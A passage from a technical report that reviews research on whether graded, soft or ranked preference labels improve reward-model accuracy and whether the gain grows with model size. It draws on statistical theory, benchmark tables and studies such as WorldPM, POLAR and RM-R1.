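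- Agreement among the four annotators raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points over the plain loss. It also matched the plain loss's final accuracy with about 30% fewer pairs.
- Annotators' own statements of strength, "slight" or "clear", added only the 0.6 points mentioned earlier. With only two grades, many comparisons by the same annotator tie and can't be ranked against each other.
- Response time, on the theory that people decide faster when a preference is strong, did poorly. Annotators also had to explain their choices and fill in other fields, which may have obscured any relationship.

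Agreement was the most useful signal, but it requires four judgements per pair. It is also different from a graded label. The gain comes from keeping vote information that binary labels discard, and a soft label based on the share of votes would keep it too.

The researchers ranked comparisons by random strengths as a control. These rankings contained no information about actual preference strength, yet training on them gave better results than the plain loss on held-out MultiPref data when both ran for three passes. The ranking loss seems to have reduced overfitting by itself. The improvement did not carry over to RewardBench 2, where only informative rankings helped. Without such a control, researchers could mistake a benefit of the loss for a benefit of the labels. Larger models might gain more from the loss if they overfit more.

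Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, propose asking annotators directly which of two preferences is stronger. The reward gap of the weaker preference then serves as the margin for the stronger one:

loss = −log σ(Δ of the stronger preference − Δ of the weaker preference).

If the stronger preference has a gap of 1 and the weaker one a gap of 0.5, the gradient for the stronger one is −0.38. The weaker gap is held fixed during the update because the model could otherwise lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. The margin adapts during training, so the developer doesn't have to assign a number to each grade. To keep training stable, Chittepu and colleagues limit the margin to between 0 and 10 and calculate it from a slowly updated copy of the model.

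They tested the method with DPO rather than a separate reward model, and measured accuracy using the rewards implied by the language model's probabilities. In the main experiments, they calculated which preference was stronger from the scores that AI models had given to responses in the UltraFeedback data set, rather than having anyone compare the preferences directly. They left out cases where the difference was small.

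They also tried two ways of choosing what to compare. Random sampling picks two preferences at random, so strong preferences serve as the training target more often. Balanced sampling, which they call iterative, gives every preference the same number of weaker ones to compare with. These are the RewardBench scores:

| Method | 3 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No margin | 75.5 | 71.6 |
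| Margin from score differences | 77.5 | 73.7 |
| Loss scaled by score differences | 77.1 | 73.0 |
| Preference comparisons, random sampling | 78.9 | 76.3 |
| Preference comparisons, balanced sampling | 76.7 | 75.4 |

The experiment covers two model sizes, so it gives a rough indication of whether size affects the gain from each method. A margin based on score differences added 2.0 points to the smaller model and 2.1 to the larger one, and scaling the loss added 1.7 and 1.4, so neither method shows any sign that size matters. Random preference comparisons helped the larger model more, adding 4.7 points compared with 3.4 for the smaller one. But the smaller model's scores are averages over six runs, while the larger model's have no error bars. The larger model also did worse than the smaller one with every method, which suggests that the training settings did not suit it.

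The preference comparisons also had a training set twice as large as the original one, so the models trained for twice as many steps. Some of the gain over the other methods may come from the extra training.

Balanced sampling raised the smaller model's accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs from 71% to 80%. This gain is hard to attribute to information about preference strength, because accuracy rose slightly when Chittepu and colleagues flipped a random share of the labels, even when they flipped half of them and so left no information about which preference was stronger. The model trained with balanced sampling also wrote worse responses than the one trained with random sampling. UltraRM, a separate reward model, scored its responses above those of the plain DPO model 58% of the time, compared with 62% for random sampling.

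A smaller experiment comes closer to real annotation. GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, compared preferences from a sample of 5,000, and the 3-billion-parameter model was trained on its judgements. Accuracy on UltraFeedback was 63%, the same as with plain DPO, and the RewardBench score was slightly lower, at 73.5 against 73.9. But UltraRM scored the trained model's responses higher than those of plain DPO 65% of the time, compared with 58% for the margin from scores. Information about preference strength may improve what a language model writes without improving its accuracy on pairs, though this result has no error bars.

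Chittepu and colleagues also describe methods that take the margin from an existing reward model, from the average of several reward models or from the average gap in a training batch. These methods adapt the margin to each pair or batch without using graded labels, so any improvement they bring does not come from richer labels.

### Agreement on direction and strength

To give the same grade, annotators must agree on both which response is better and by how much. Wang and colleagues reported a raw agreement of 0.489 in HelpSteer2, measured with quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size. A disagreement between "much better" for one response and "much better" for the other counts far more than one between "better" and "slightly better" for the same response. Because this kappa combines direction and strength in one number, it doesn't show how much of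 the disagreement is about strength alone.

The higher figure after cleaning is little evidence of how well annotators agree, because discarding outlying judgements would raise agreement even among people who were guessing. Averaging the remaining three judgements and rounding also changes the grades. For example, 1, 1 and 3 become 2 ("better"), which no one chose, and −1, −1 and 1 become 0, even though two of the three annotators preferred the same response. The final grade is partly a measure of agreement, like the signal that worked best for *ResponseRank*.

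Strong grades seem more dependable than slight ones. The two responses' helpfulness ratings differed by 3 or 4 points in 93.4% of cases graded "much better", but by 1 point in only 58.0% of those graded "slightly better". Slight preferences also varied more with the order of the responses. Annotators slightly preferred the second response in 18.5% of all tasks and the first in 14.8%, which accounts for most of the overall preference for the second. Annotators may be biased towards the response they read last, or the second response may have come from a better model more often.

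A more controlled study, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), supports collecting choices rather than ratings, at least for learning the order of items. In it, 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings in three categories, with the same five experts judging every painting in a category. They rated each painting from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition, and also compared pairs of paintings, with ties allowed.

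Zhao and colleagues turned each expert's judgements into a ranking of the paintings and measured how well the rankings agreed. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.795 for the comparisons and 0.697 for the ratings. Agreement was higher for the comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality, and the gap tended to be larger for more subjective qualities. There were about 12 times as many comparisons as ratings, but agreement was still higher for the comparisons when Zhao and colleagues used equal numbers of each.

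This shows that the same people agree more on an order when they compare items than when they rate them separately. It doesn't show that people agree less on strength than on direction, because the experts never said how strong their preferences were. Ratings were still useful for setting the scale. Two statistical methods for turning the comparisons into scores gave nearly identical results when Zhao and colleagues anchored them to paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on. Without the anchors, the average difference between the two sets of scores rose from 0.16 to 0.28 points on the five-point scale. Paintings are very different from chatbot responses, but the finding fits the HelpSteer2 result that a model trained first on ratings and then on graded comparisons did better than one trained on either alone.

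Disagreement about strength may not matter much for accuracy. Afsharrad and colleagues corrupted the HelpSteer2 grades and trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on them with the ordered logit loss. In one test, they moved grades up or down one step at random, which can turn a slight preference into a tie but never reverse it. In the other, they replaced grades with random ones, which often reverses the preference.

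| Share of labels corrupted | Moved by one step: RewardBench (%) | Replaced at random: RewardBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3 | 84.3 |
| 25% | 82.8 | 80.4 |
| 50% | 82.9 | 75.7 |
| 75% | 80.8 | 72.2 |
| 100% | 84.6 | 53.2 |

Moving every grade by one step did no visible harm. The scores in that column vary by almost 4 points without any trend, and Afsharrad and colleagues treat this variation as noise. Only one of the ordered logit's seven wins over the older losses was larger than this variation. The upward and downward errors probably cancel out over many similar pairs, so the reward model can still learn which preferences are strong on average. If rough grades work as well as exact ones for an 8-billion-parameter model, any extra benefit a larger model gets from exact grades may be too small for an accuracy test to detect.

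## What statistical theory predicts about size and label detail

A reward model can be wrong because no setting of its parameters represents the true reward. Statisticians call this approximation error, and more data does not remove it. The model can also be wrong because its training labels are too few or too noisy to show which setting is best. This is called estimation error. A larger model usually has lower approximation error because it can represent more functions, but it may have higher estimation error because it has more ways to fit noise in the data.

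Finer labels should mainly reduce estimation error, because they contain less noise. Whether they help larger models more therefore depends on how estimation error changes with size.

### How the two errors change with size

*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) derives upper bounds on the approximation error and estimation error of a neural network reward model trained on comparisons. The bound on approximation error falls as the network gets wider or deeper. The bound on estimation error falls as the number of comparisons grows, but rises with the number of layers and parameters.

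They also trained networks with between 64 and about 20 million parameters on 16,384 simulated binary comparisons, with 50 runs for each design. They measured regret, the true reward a user loses by taking the highest-scoring response instead of the best one. Regret fell at first as the networks grew, stayed nearly level over a broad range of sizes, and then rose. Finer labels should help the largest networks most, since estimation error dominates there, and the smallest least. But the inputs were ten random numbers rather than text, and the networks had no pre-training.

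### The unbiasedness assumption

The main theoretical case for finer labels comes from *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*. The paper treats each label as a number from 0 to 1 that estimates the true preference probability, meaning the share of a population that would prefer the first response. It assumes only that the labels for a pair of responses average out to this probability, whatever scale the annotators use. The paper compares this to a competition, reported in 1907, to guess the weight of an ox. The 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198.

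Suppose that 80% of people would prefer A to B. A binary label is then 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. A three-level scale adds 0.5 for a tie. If annotators choose 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4, the average is still 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, but the labels stay closer to it:

binary variance = 0.8 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.2 × (0 − 0.8)² = 0.16

three-level variance = 0.6 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.4 × (0.5 − 0.8)² = 0.06.

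The same construction works for any scale. If the true probability p lies between two levels, the label takes the upper level with probability (p − lower) / (upper − lower) and the lower level otherwise. Its variance is (upper − p) × (p − lower). The table assumes the best case, in which annotators always use the two levels nearest to p.

| True preference probability | Binary | Three levels (0, 0.5, 1) | Five levels (0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1) |
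|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

A third level removes the most noise from close choices, where a forced choice is little better than a coin toss.

The soft-label loss is linear in the label, so its average depends only on the average label. With unlimited data, a reward model would therefore learn the same rewards from any unbiased labels, binary or not. This means finer labels can reduce estimation error but not approximation error. The result does not apply to the margin and scaled losses, which change the model's training target.

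If annotators don't use the scale as the assumption requires, more data will not correct the error. Suppose they all call A "slightly better" and the developer converts this to 0.65. The labels then have no variance, but the model learns 0.65 instead of 0.8. It still ranks A above B, so its accuracy may not suffer, but the reward gap is too small. To prevent this, the paper suggests telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. Without such an instruction, the assumption is doubtful, since annotators from the two HelpSteer3 contractors seem to have used the same grades differently.

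### The Rademacher theorem

The paper's next question is how label detail affects Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of models can fit random signs. A coin toss assigns each training example +1 or −1. Each model's score is the average of its losses after each loss is multiplied by its example's sign, so a model scores high if it has high losses on the +1 examples and low losses on the −1 examples. The Rademacher complexity is the expected value of the highest score in the class, over all coin tosses and data sets. A class that can follow any pattern of signs can also fit the noise in its labels.

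The measure matters because of a standard result, which holds with high probability:

true loss ≤ training loss + 2 × Rademacher complexity + a term that shrinks with more data.

The theorem states that unbiased finer labels never give a higher Rademacher complexity than binary labels. The proof relies on being able to turn finer labels into binary ones by adding noise, for example by tossing a coin to change each 0.5 into 0 or 1. On average, this noise can only make it easier for some model in the class to match the random signs.

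The theorem holds for any class of models, and so for any size. A class that contains a single model cannot adapt to the signs, so its complexity is zero with either kind of label. If a class can assign any probability from 0.05 to 0.95 to each pair independently, and the true probability is always 0.8, its complexity is 1.47 with binary labels and 1.05 with the three-level labels above. Finer labels therefore help the flexible class more, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the benefit rises steadily between these two extremes.

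The bound is also loose for the flexible class. Even with three-level labels, it allows the true loss to exceed the training loss by 2.1, whereas a model that gives every pair a probability of 0.5 has a loss of only 0.69. Large reward models can memorise many of their labels, so they may be closer to the flexible class than to the other extreme.

A lower upper bound on the error does not guarantee a lower error. Luo and colleagues derive a bound for the error in the learned rewards that also covers comparisons with ties. If reward gaps can reach 3 and ties follow an ordered logit with thresholds at −0.5 and 0.5, this bound is about 1.8 times as high with ties as without them, even though the tie option gives the reward model more information.

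### Why the saving could grow with size

Linear regression gives a more direct estimate. A regression with d parameters and n examples has an estimation error of about

estimation error = label variance × d / n.

With 1,000 examples and the two variances from the 80% example, this gives:

| Parameters | Binary labels | Three-level labels | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0016 | 0.0006 | 0.001 |
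| 100 | 0.0160 | 0.0060 | 0.010 |

The three-level labels remove 62.5% of the estimation error at both sizes. The absolute reduction is ten times as large for the larger model because it starts with ten times as much error, so the interaction between size and label detail is positive.

A similar rule holds for a simple kind of reward model. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the language model is fixed, that training adjusts only the final layer, and that this layer can represent the true reward exactly. Under the Bradley–Terry model, their bound on the squared error of the learned weights is then roughly proportional to d/n. The bound depends on d in the same way for rankings under the Plackett–Luce model, whether training uses the full likelihood or rank-breaking. If rankings reduce the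 error by the same proportion at every size, the absolute reduction also grows with d.

In this setting, d is the length of the internal state that the final layer reads, and it grows much more slowly than the parameter count. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives this length as 4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and 8,192 for the 70-billion-parameter one. A tenfold increase in model size therefore only doubles d and the predicted saving. For the 6,766 training pairs in HelpSteer2, d/n would be 0.61 for the smaller model and 1.21 for the larger. Once d exceeds n, the regression formula no longer applies, because many different sets of weights fit the data equally well. Developers usually train the other layers too, which takes most reward models even further from these conditions.

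Finer labels could also change which model size is best. Suppose that approximation error is 1/d, so that the total error with 1,000 examples is

total error = 1/d + label variance × d / 1,000.

The total error is lowest at d = 79 with binary labels and at d = 129 with three-level labels. If the developer switches to three-level labels but keeps the smaller model, the error falls from 0.025 to 0.017. Moving to the larger model as well lowers it to about 0.015, so in this example finer labels are best combined with a larger model.

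### Why pre-training could reverse the prediction

The regression formula assumes that every parameter must be learned from the labels, but a pre-trained reward model already has much of what it needs. If a large language model has a clear internal representation of factual accuracy, a few comparisons may be enough to show that people prefer accurate answers. A smaller model might have to combine many weaker signals and learn a weight for each one from the labels.

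The larger model could then behave as if it had fewer parameters to estimate. Suppose the small model has the estimation error of a 100-parameter regression and the large model has that of a 50-parameter regression. With 1,000 examples, the three-level labels reduce this error by 0.010 for the small model and 0.005 for the large one, so the interaction is negative. None of these theorems establishes how pre-training changes the effective number of parameters, so theory does not determine whether the interaction is positive, negative or zero.

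The size of the interaction also depends on the measure of error. Reducing the error in a predicted probability improves accuracy only if it moves the prediction to the correct side of 0.5. For regret, Luo and colleagues prove an upper bound proportional to the cube root of the squared error in the rewards. If regret followed this bound, the saving in the table would be only about twice as large for 100 parameters as for 10, rather than ten times. The bound tightens when people clearly prefer the best response to its alternatives. In the limit of the clearest preferences, regret is proportional to the squared error itself, which would restore the tenfold difference.

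### When binary labels recover a ranking faster

A theorem in *When Less Is More* (Xu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) seems to contradict the case for finer labels. The paper studies how to rank a fixed set of items by adding up scores when many people compare each pair. With graded labels, "much better" might count as 2 and "slightly better" as 1, while with binary labels every win counts as 1. The paper proves that binary labels recover the true order faster. As the number of comparisons per pair grows, the expected share of wrongly ordered pairs with binary labels becomes negligible relative to the share with graded labels.

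The explanation lies in how their model generates the grades. If γ is the true difference between two items, the probability of grade k is proportional to

exp(φ(sign(k) × γ) + ψ(k)).

Here φ is an increasing function that makes the better item more likely to win, and ψ sets how common each grade is. The function ψ has the same value for k and −k. For any two grades that favour the same item, the φ term is identical and cancels:

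P(much better) / P(slightly better) = exp(ψ(2) − ψ(1)).

The true difference γ no longer appears, so in this model the stated strength of a preference does not depend on it. In the seasons example, an annotator who prefers A would be just as likely to call it "much better" whether the alternative is B or the incorrect D. A method that adds up the grades therefore weights the votes at random.

Suppose that each of 100 annotators has a 60% chance of preferring A to B. Whichever response they prefer, four in five call it "slightly better", which counts as 1, and the rest call it "much better", which counts as 4. Counting wins ranks A first about 98% of the time, and adding the grades does so about 95% of the time. Adding the grades would require about 159 annotators to be as accurate as counting wins with 100.

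Even under this model, the graded data contain all the information in the binary data. A maximum-likelihood method with the correct model would ignore the strengths and reach the same ranking from either kind of label. The theorem therefore shows that counting can misuse grades, and some reward-model losses have the same weakness. The scaled and soft-label losses convert grades into weights or probabilities, and if a data set contains many comparisons of one pair, both favour the response with the higher total. They would also do worse than the plain loss if stated strengths were random.

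The result does not contradict the Rademacher theorem, because the two theorems make incompatible assumptions. Return to the pair for which 80% of people prefer A, and suppose that annotators choose "slightly better" and "much better" equally often, whatever the true gap. If the developer converts these grades to 0.75 and 1 for A, and to 0.25 and 0 for B, the average label is

0.8 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 0.125 = 0.725.

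This is below 0.8, so the labels are biased. Under the model in *When Less Is More*, the average label can match the true probability for every pair only if all labels are binary (0 or 1).

The ordered logit that Afsharrad and colleagues use makes the opposite assumption, that a wider reward gap makes strong grades more likely. Fisher information measures how precisely a label determines an unknown quantity, in this case the reward gap. With the thresholds of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 from the earlier example, the comparison is:

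| True reward gap | Binary label | Seven-grade label | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 6.2 |

At a gap of 3, about 95% of annotators make the same choice, so each binary label reveals little about the size of the gap. The grades still vary, and they show whether the gap is closer to 2 or 4. But accuracy depends only on the sign of the gap, which is already easy to learn for such a pair.

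Real grades probably fall between the two models. The HelpSteer2 grades tracked the differences in helpfulness ratings, so they were not random, but they were noisy. A larger reward model may be able to fit more of that noise, in which case poor grades could harm large models more than small ones.

Xu and colleagues also tested their prediction on MovieLens, a data set of film ratings. For each pair of popular films, they used 70% of the comparisons to predict which film the remaining users had rated higher. Counting wins was more accurate than adding up rating differences. This test favours counting even if preference strengths are meaningful. If six people in ten slightly prefer one film and four strongly prefer the other, adding up the differences may pick the second film, but most of the remaining users will have rated the first one higher.

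### Information that binary comparisons never contain

Finer labels can sometimes do more than reduce estimation error. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that if labels record only which response is better, no training method can always select the most preferred language model, however many comparisons it has. The paper calls these comparisons "ordinal", but this report calls them binary.

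The difficulty comes from trade-offs between prompts. Suppose one language model explains the seasons slightly more clearly than another but recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine. Each model wins one comparison. To choose between them, the developer has to know that the second difference matters far more, and the developer cannot learn this from more comparisons of the same kind.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the proportion of votes reveals the strength of a preference only if people disagree more about small differences than about large ones. If everyone prefers the clearer of two explanations and everyone prefers a safe dose to an unsafe one, both proportions are 100%, even though the dose matters more. A grade that estimates the share of people who would agree has the same limitation. To distinguish these cases, annotators would have to state how much each difference matters.

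A larger reward model cannot recover information that the labels lack, so a model of any size could benefit from such grades. Smaller models might benefit more, because a model that cannot satisfy every preference has to get some pairs wrong, and the grades would show which mistakes matter least. Based on the losses for 100 validation examples during training, *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* reports that DPO makes such trade-offs. An accuracy test that weights every pair equally would not show the benefit, because a mistake about the medicine would count no more than one about the seasons.

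## How reward-model accuracy changes with size and model family

Theory doesn't settle whether richer labels help larger reward models more or less than smaller ones, partly because pre-training changes how much a reward model still has to learn from its labels. Experiments on size alone provide a baseline. Finer labels have less to add if larger reward models already predict preferences much better from binary comparisons. If larger models hardly improve, something other than capacity is limiting them, possibly the labels.

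### Forum votes at three model sizes

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites whose users vote answers up or down. They treated the answer with more net votes as the better one, so the labels were binary. They trained reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, all from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Each training run made one pass through the data, with the same learning rate and batch size.

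They tracked the Bradley–Terry loss on 12 test sets of three kinds as the amount of training data grew:

- Adversarial tests pair a sound response with one that reads well but contains a factual error, strays off topic or leaves something out. The loss fell steadily at all three sizes.
- Objective tests have a correct answer, as in mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The 1.5B model failed to generalise to any of the six. The 7B model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, while the 72B model improved on all six.
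- Subjective tests record which response people or GPT-4 preferred. More data did not lower the loss at any size, and the 7B and 72B models performed about equally well.

Strength labels are most like the subjective tests, because whether one response is "slightly" or "much" better than another is often a matter of opinion, unlike whether a proof is correct. If a tenfold increase in size doesn't help a reward model predict opinions, there is less reason to expect it to help predict strength labels.

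But the flat results may partly reflect the tests. Wang and colleagues found that reward models rely heavily on length early in training. At that stage, one model picked the better forum answer 82% of the time when it was longer, but only 57% when it was shorter. Almost all the later improvement came from cases where the better answer was shorter. Larger models and longer training both weakened the link between length and reward, which makes a reward model look worse on a test whose judges favour long responses.

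Once the reward gaps were corrected for length and formatting, the 72B model did better than the 7B model on the subjective tests, except on GPT-4's judgements, where it was still slightly behind. More training data still didn't help, and the correction made little difference on HelpSteer2, whose annotators followed detailed guidelines. Style therefore partly explains why a larger model hadn't helped, but not why more data didn't.

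The two larger models also chose the best of 256 responses to each prompt in two chatbot benchmarks, and another AI model judged their choices. The 72B model's choices were clearly better on Arena Hard, whose instructions ask for concise answers. On Alpaca Eval, the two models were hard to tell apart until the scores were corrected for length.

Disagreement among annotators also limits how much any model can improve. The contractors who labelled InstructGPT's data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. At that rate, even a perfect reward model would match between 73% and 84% of individual choices, depending on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. The best 72B model matched 69% of choices by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers. If those users agree about as often as the contractors did, there is only a little room for improvement.

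### What size adds after fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues also trained the 7B and 72B models on three ordinary preference data sets, without the forum data. They used every data set as binary comparisons, taking HelpSteer2's preferences from its helpfulness ratings. This table shows how many percentage points more accurate the 72B model was than the 7B model, averaged over each kind of test and corrected for style.

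| Tests | HelpSteer2 (7,000 pairs) | UltraFeedback (100,000 pairs) | RLHFlow (800,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective (3 tests) | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Objective (8 tests) | 2.4 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| Adversarial (3 tests) | 3.5 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Safety (4 tests) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Size helps least on the subjective and safety tests. Both models score above 97% on one subjective test, which leaves little room for a difference between them, but excluding that test raises the gains on subjective tests only to 2.4, 1.7 and 1.3 points.

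On objective tests, the larger model's advantage grows with the size of the data set. This may be because a large model needs more label information before its extra capacity is useful, which would suggest that richer labels help larger models more. But the three data sets also differ in their prompts, responses and annotators, and any of these differences could produce the same pattern.

The forum data provides a better test of whether larger models gain more from extra labels, because each model was fine-tuned both with and without it. These are the gains in accuracy from training on the 15 million forum pairs first:

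| Tests | Model size | HelpSteer2 | UltraFeedback | RLHFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | 7B | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| | 72B | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Objective | 7B | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| | 72B | 5.2 | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| Adversarial | 7B | 4.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| | 72B | 3.4 | −0.5 | −0.4 |

On objective tests, the forum data helped the 72B model twice as much as the 7B model when added to 7,000 other pairs, but half as much when added to 800,000. On adversarial tests, it always helped the smaller model more. The scores have no error bars, so the smaller differences may be noise. Still, richer labels could also help larger models more on some kinds of test and smaller models more on others, and an experiment that reports only an overall average might miss both effects.

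All of the forum labels were binary, although the votes also gave a rough measure of how strong each preference was. Wang and colleagues chose binary labels partly because a 2021 Anthropic study had found that they worked better than rankings for this kind of training. They also trained separate models on pairs with vote gaps of 1–2, 3–5, 6–10 and at least 11, and concluded that the size of the gap did not matter. On RewardBench, accuracy rose from 79.9% for the smallest gaps to 85.2% for the largest, but on RM-Bench it fell from 75.2% to 71.1%.

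Strength labels might still help. The experiment varied which pairs the models trained on, but the training labels didn't include the size of the vote gap. That gap is also a poor measure of preference strength, because answers to popular questions collect more votes.

### What a power law in loss implies for accuracy

Some studies summarise the effect of size with a power law, in which each tenfold increase in size reduces the loss by the same percentage. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) fits a power law to reward models called POLAR. These models first learn to recognise whether two responses come from the same language model. They receive a prompt, a reference response and a candidate response, and the Bradley–Terry loss trains them to give the candidate a higher reward when it comes from the same model as the reference. This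 training needs no human labels, so the dataset can be very large.

They trained five models with between 50 million and 1 billion parameters on up to 54 billion tokens (short pieces of text). For N parameters, the fitted validation loss was

loss = 0.9 × N^(−0.0425).

The fit was close (R² = 0.989), but the exponent is small, so a model ten times as large has a loss about 9% lower. Halving the loss would take a model about 12 million times as large. The formula gives a loss of 0.42 at 50 million parameters and 0.37 at 1 billion.

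A lower loss doesn't have to mean higher accuracy. Accuracy depends only on whether each reward gap has the right sign, while the loss also depends on the size of the gap. Three invented reward models, tested on the same four pairs, show the difference:

| Reward model | Reward gaps (preferred minus other) | Average loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 1, 1, −1 | 0.56 | 75% |
| Second | 3, 3, 3, −1 | 0.36 | 75% |
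| Third | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.60 | 100% |

The second model has a much lower loss than the first but the same accuracy, and the third has the highest loss even though it gets every pair right. The loss does limit the number of mistakes. Each wrongly ranked pair has a loss of at least 0.69, so a model with an average loss of 0.37 can get at most 54% of pairs wrong. This only guarantees an accuracy of at least 46%, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

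Loss and accuracy usually improve together, but a power law for one can't be used to forecast the other unless both have been measured. Likewise, graded labels may lower the loss without changing the accuracy.

The POLAR models show that a lower predicted loss can bring little improvement on tests of human preference. Dou and colleagues built versions with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on human rankings of three responses. The best response served as the reference, and the model learned to score the second-best above the worst. The power law, extended to these sizes, predicts a loss about 6% lower for the 7B model, but the two models performed similarly on preference tests. On science and engineering questions, for example, the larger one was only 1.3 points ahead. It was clearly better, however, at providing rewards for training language models. Versions fine-tuned without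 the first stage of training were also competitive on preference tests.

There are two further reasons not to apply this power law to human preferences. First, the loss in the formula measures how well a model recognises the source of a response, not how well it predicts what people prefer. Second, the formula lets the loss fall towards zero as models grow, whereas a power law for human labels would eventually have to level off above zero because annotators disagree. If 80% of people prefer A to B, even a perfect reward model has an average loss of 0.50 on that pair.

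Training loss also does not always fall smoothly. In the WorldPM experiments, the 72B model's loss dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million preference pairs, which a curve fitted to the earlier data would not have predicted.

### Training gains that grow with size

The clearest report that larger reward models gain more from training comes from work on generative reward models. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models to reason before giving a verdict. For a conversational prompt, the model writes weighted criteria and compares the two responses against them. For a mathematics or coding problem, it first solves the problem itself.

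Training has two stages. The model first imitates about 8,700 written judgements from stronger AI systems. It then practises on binary comparisons through reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. These are the accuracies after both stages:

| Model size | RewardBench (%) | RM-Bench (%) | RMB (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 85.2 | 70.2 | 66.4 | 73.9 |
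| 14B | 88.2 | 76.1 | 69.2 | 77.8 |
| 32B | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |

RMB is a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 made most of its judgements, and people checked them. The 6.6-point rise on RMB contrasts with WorldPM's flat subjective results, which included RMB's helpfulness part. Larger models can therefore get better at predicting this kind of judgement under some training methods. WorldPM was trained on data from forum users, whose tastes may differ from GPT-4's.

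Chen and colleagues also compared each model with the same model before training. The relative improvement increased with size from 7B to 14B to 32B. They drew a straight line through these three points, extended it to 3B and 72B, and described the result as strong support for a scaling law. Three points are too few to establish the shape of a trend, and all three models come from one family. But the increase goes against the idea that larger models gain less from additional training.

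It is unclear how far this applies to richer labels. The written judgements explain why one response is better, which a binary label does not. A larger model may learn better from these explanations, but the comparison with an untrained model measures the effect of the whole procedure, including the training on binary labels.

Another experiment did isolate the effect of the explanations, but only at 32B. The model averaged 79.2% accuracy when its roughly 9,000 training examples included the written judgements and 76.6% when they included only the verdicts. Repeating this at 7B and 14B would show whether the 2.6-point gain depends on model size.

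### Smaller reward models that do better

Size is less dependable for scalar reward models. Chen and colleagues point to two developers whose smaller reward model had a higher average score than their larger one:

| Reward model | RewardBench (%) | RM-Bench (%) | RMB (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2, 7B | 87.6 | 67.1 | 67.1 | 73.9 |
| InternLM2, 20B | 90.2 | 68.3 | 62.9 | 73.6 |
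| Skywork, 8B | 92.5 | 70.1 | 69.3 | 77.5 |
| Skywork, 27B | 93.8 | 67.3 | 60.2 | 73.8 |

RMB accounts for most of the difference in both cases. Without it, the 20B InternLM2 model would average higher than the 7B one, and the 8B Skywork model would lead the 27B one by less than a point. Even with RMB, the two InternLM2 models are effectively tied, with averages only 0.3 points apart. The Skywork difference is larger, but it could be due to model family, since the 8B model was built on Llama 3.1 and the 27B model on Gemma 2.

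The RMB results are still unexplained. The larger models may have fitted the preferences in their training data more closely, and those preferences may have differed from the ones in RMB. If so, more capacity helped on comparisons like those in the training data and hurt on others. An experiment on label detail could have the same problem, because grades also reflect the habits of one group of annotators, so it would need at least one test with judgements from a different source.

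*Tiny Reward Models* (Pan, 2025) shows how accurate much smaller models can be. The models are encoders, which read text in both directions and are trained to fill in missing words. Each one receives an instruction and two responses, followed by a sentence such as "The better option is choice …", and predicts the missing number. Pan trained a separate model for each subject and a single model for all of them.

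| Reward model | Chat (%) | Reasoning (%) | Safety (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder specialists, 150M | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| Encoder specialists, 400M | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
| Single encoder for all subjects, 400M | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| Llama3-SteerLM-RM, 70B | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 91.0 |

The 400M specialists scored nearly as high on safety as a 70B model, which is 175 times their size, and slightly higher on reasoning, but 11 points lower on chat. Extra training on conversations raised their chat score to 83.9%. The comparison favored the specialists because each handled only one subject and saw both responses at once, while the standard RewardBench procedure scores each response separately. The 70B model was also a fairly weak baseline, since what appears to be the same model did poorly on other benchmarks, scoring 52.5% on RM-Bench in the comparison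 by Chen and colleagues.

Specialising mattered more than size here. The 150M specialists beat the 400M general model by 2.8 points overall, although larger specialists did better than smaller ones. This suggests that limited capacity holds a small model back when it has to learn many kinds of preference. If so, a small reward model might make good use of graded labels in a narrow subject but not in a broad data set such as HelpSteer2.

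### Family, generation and size

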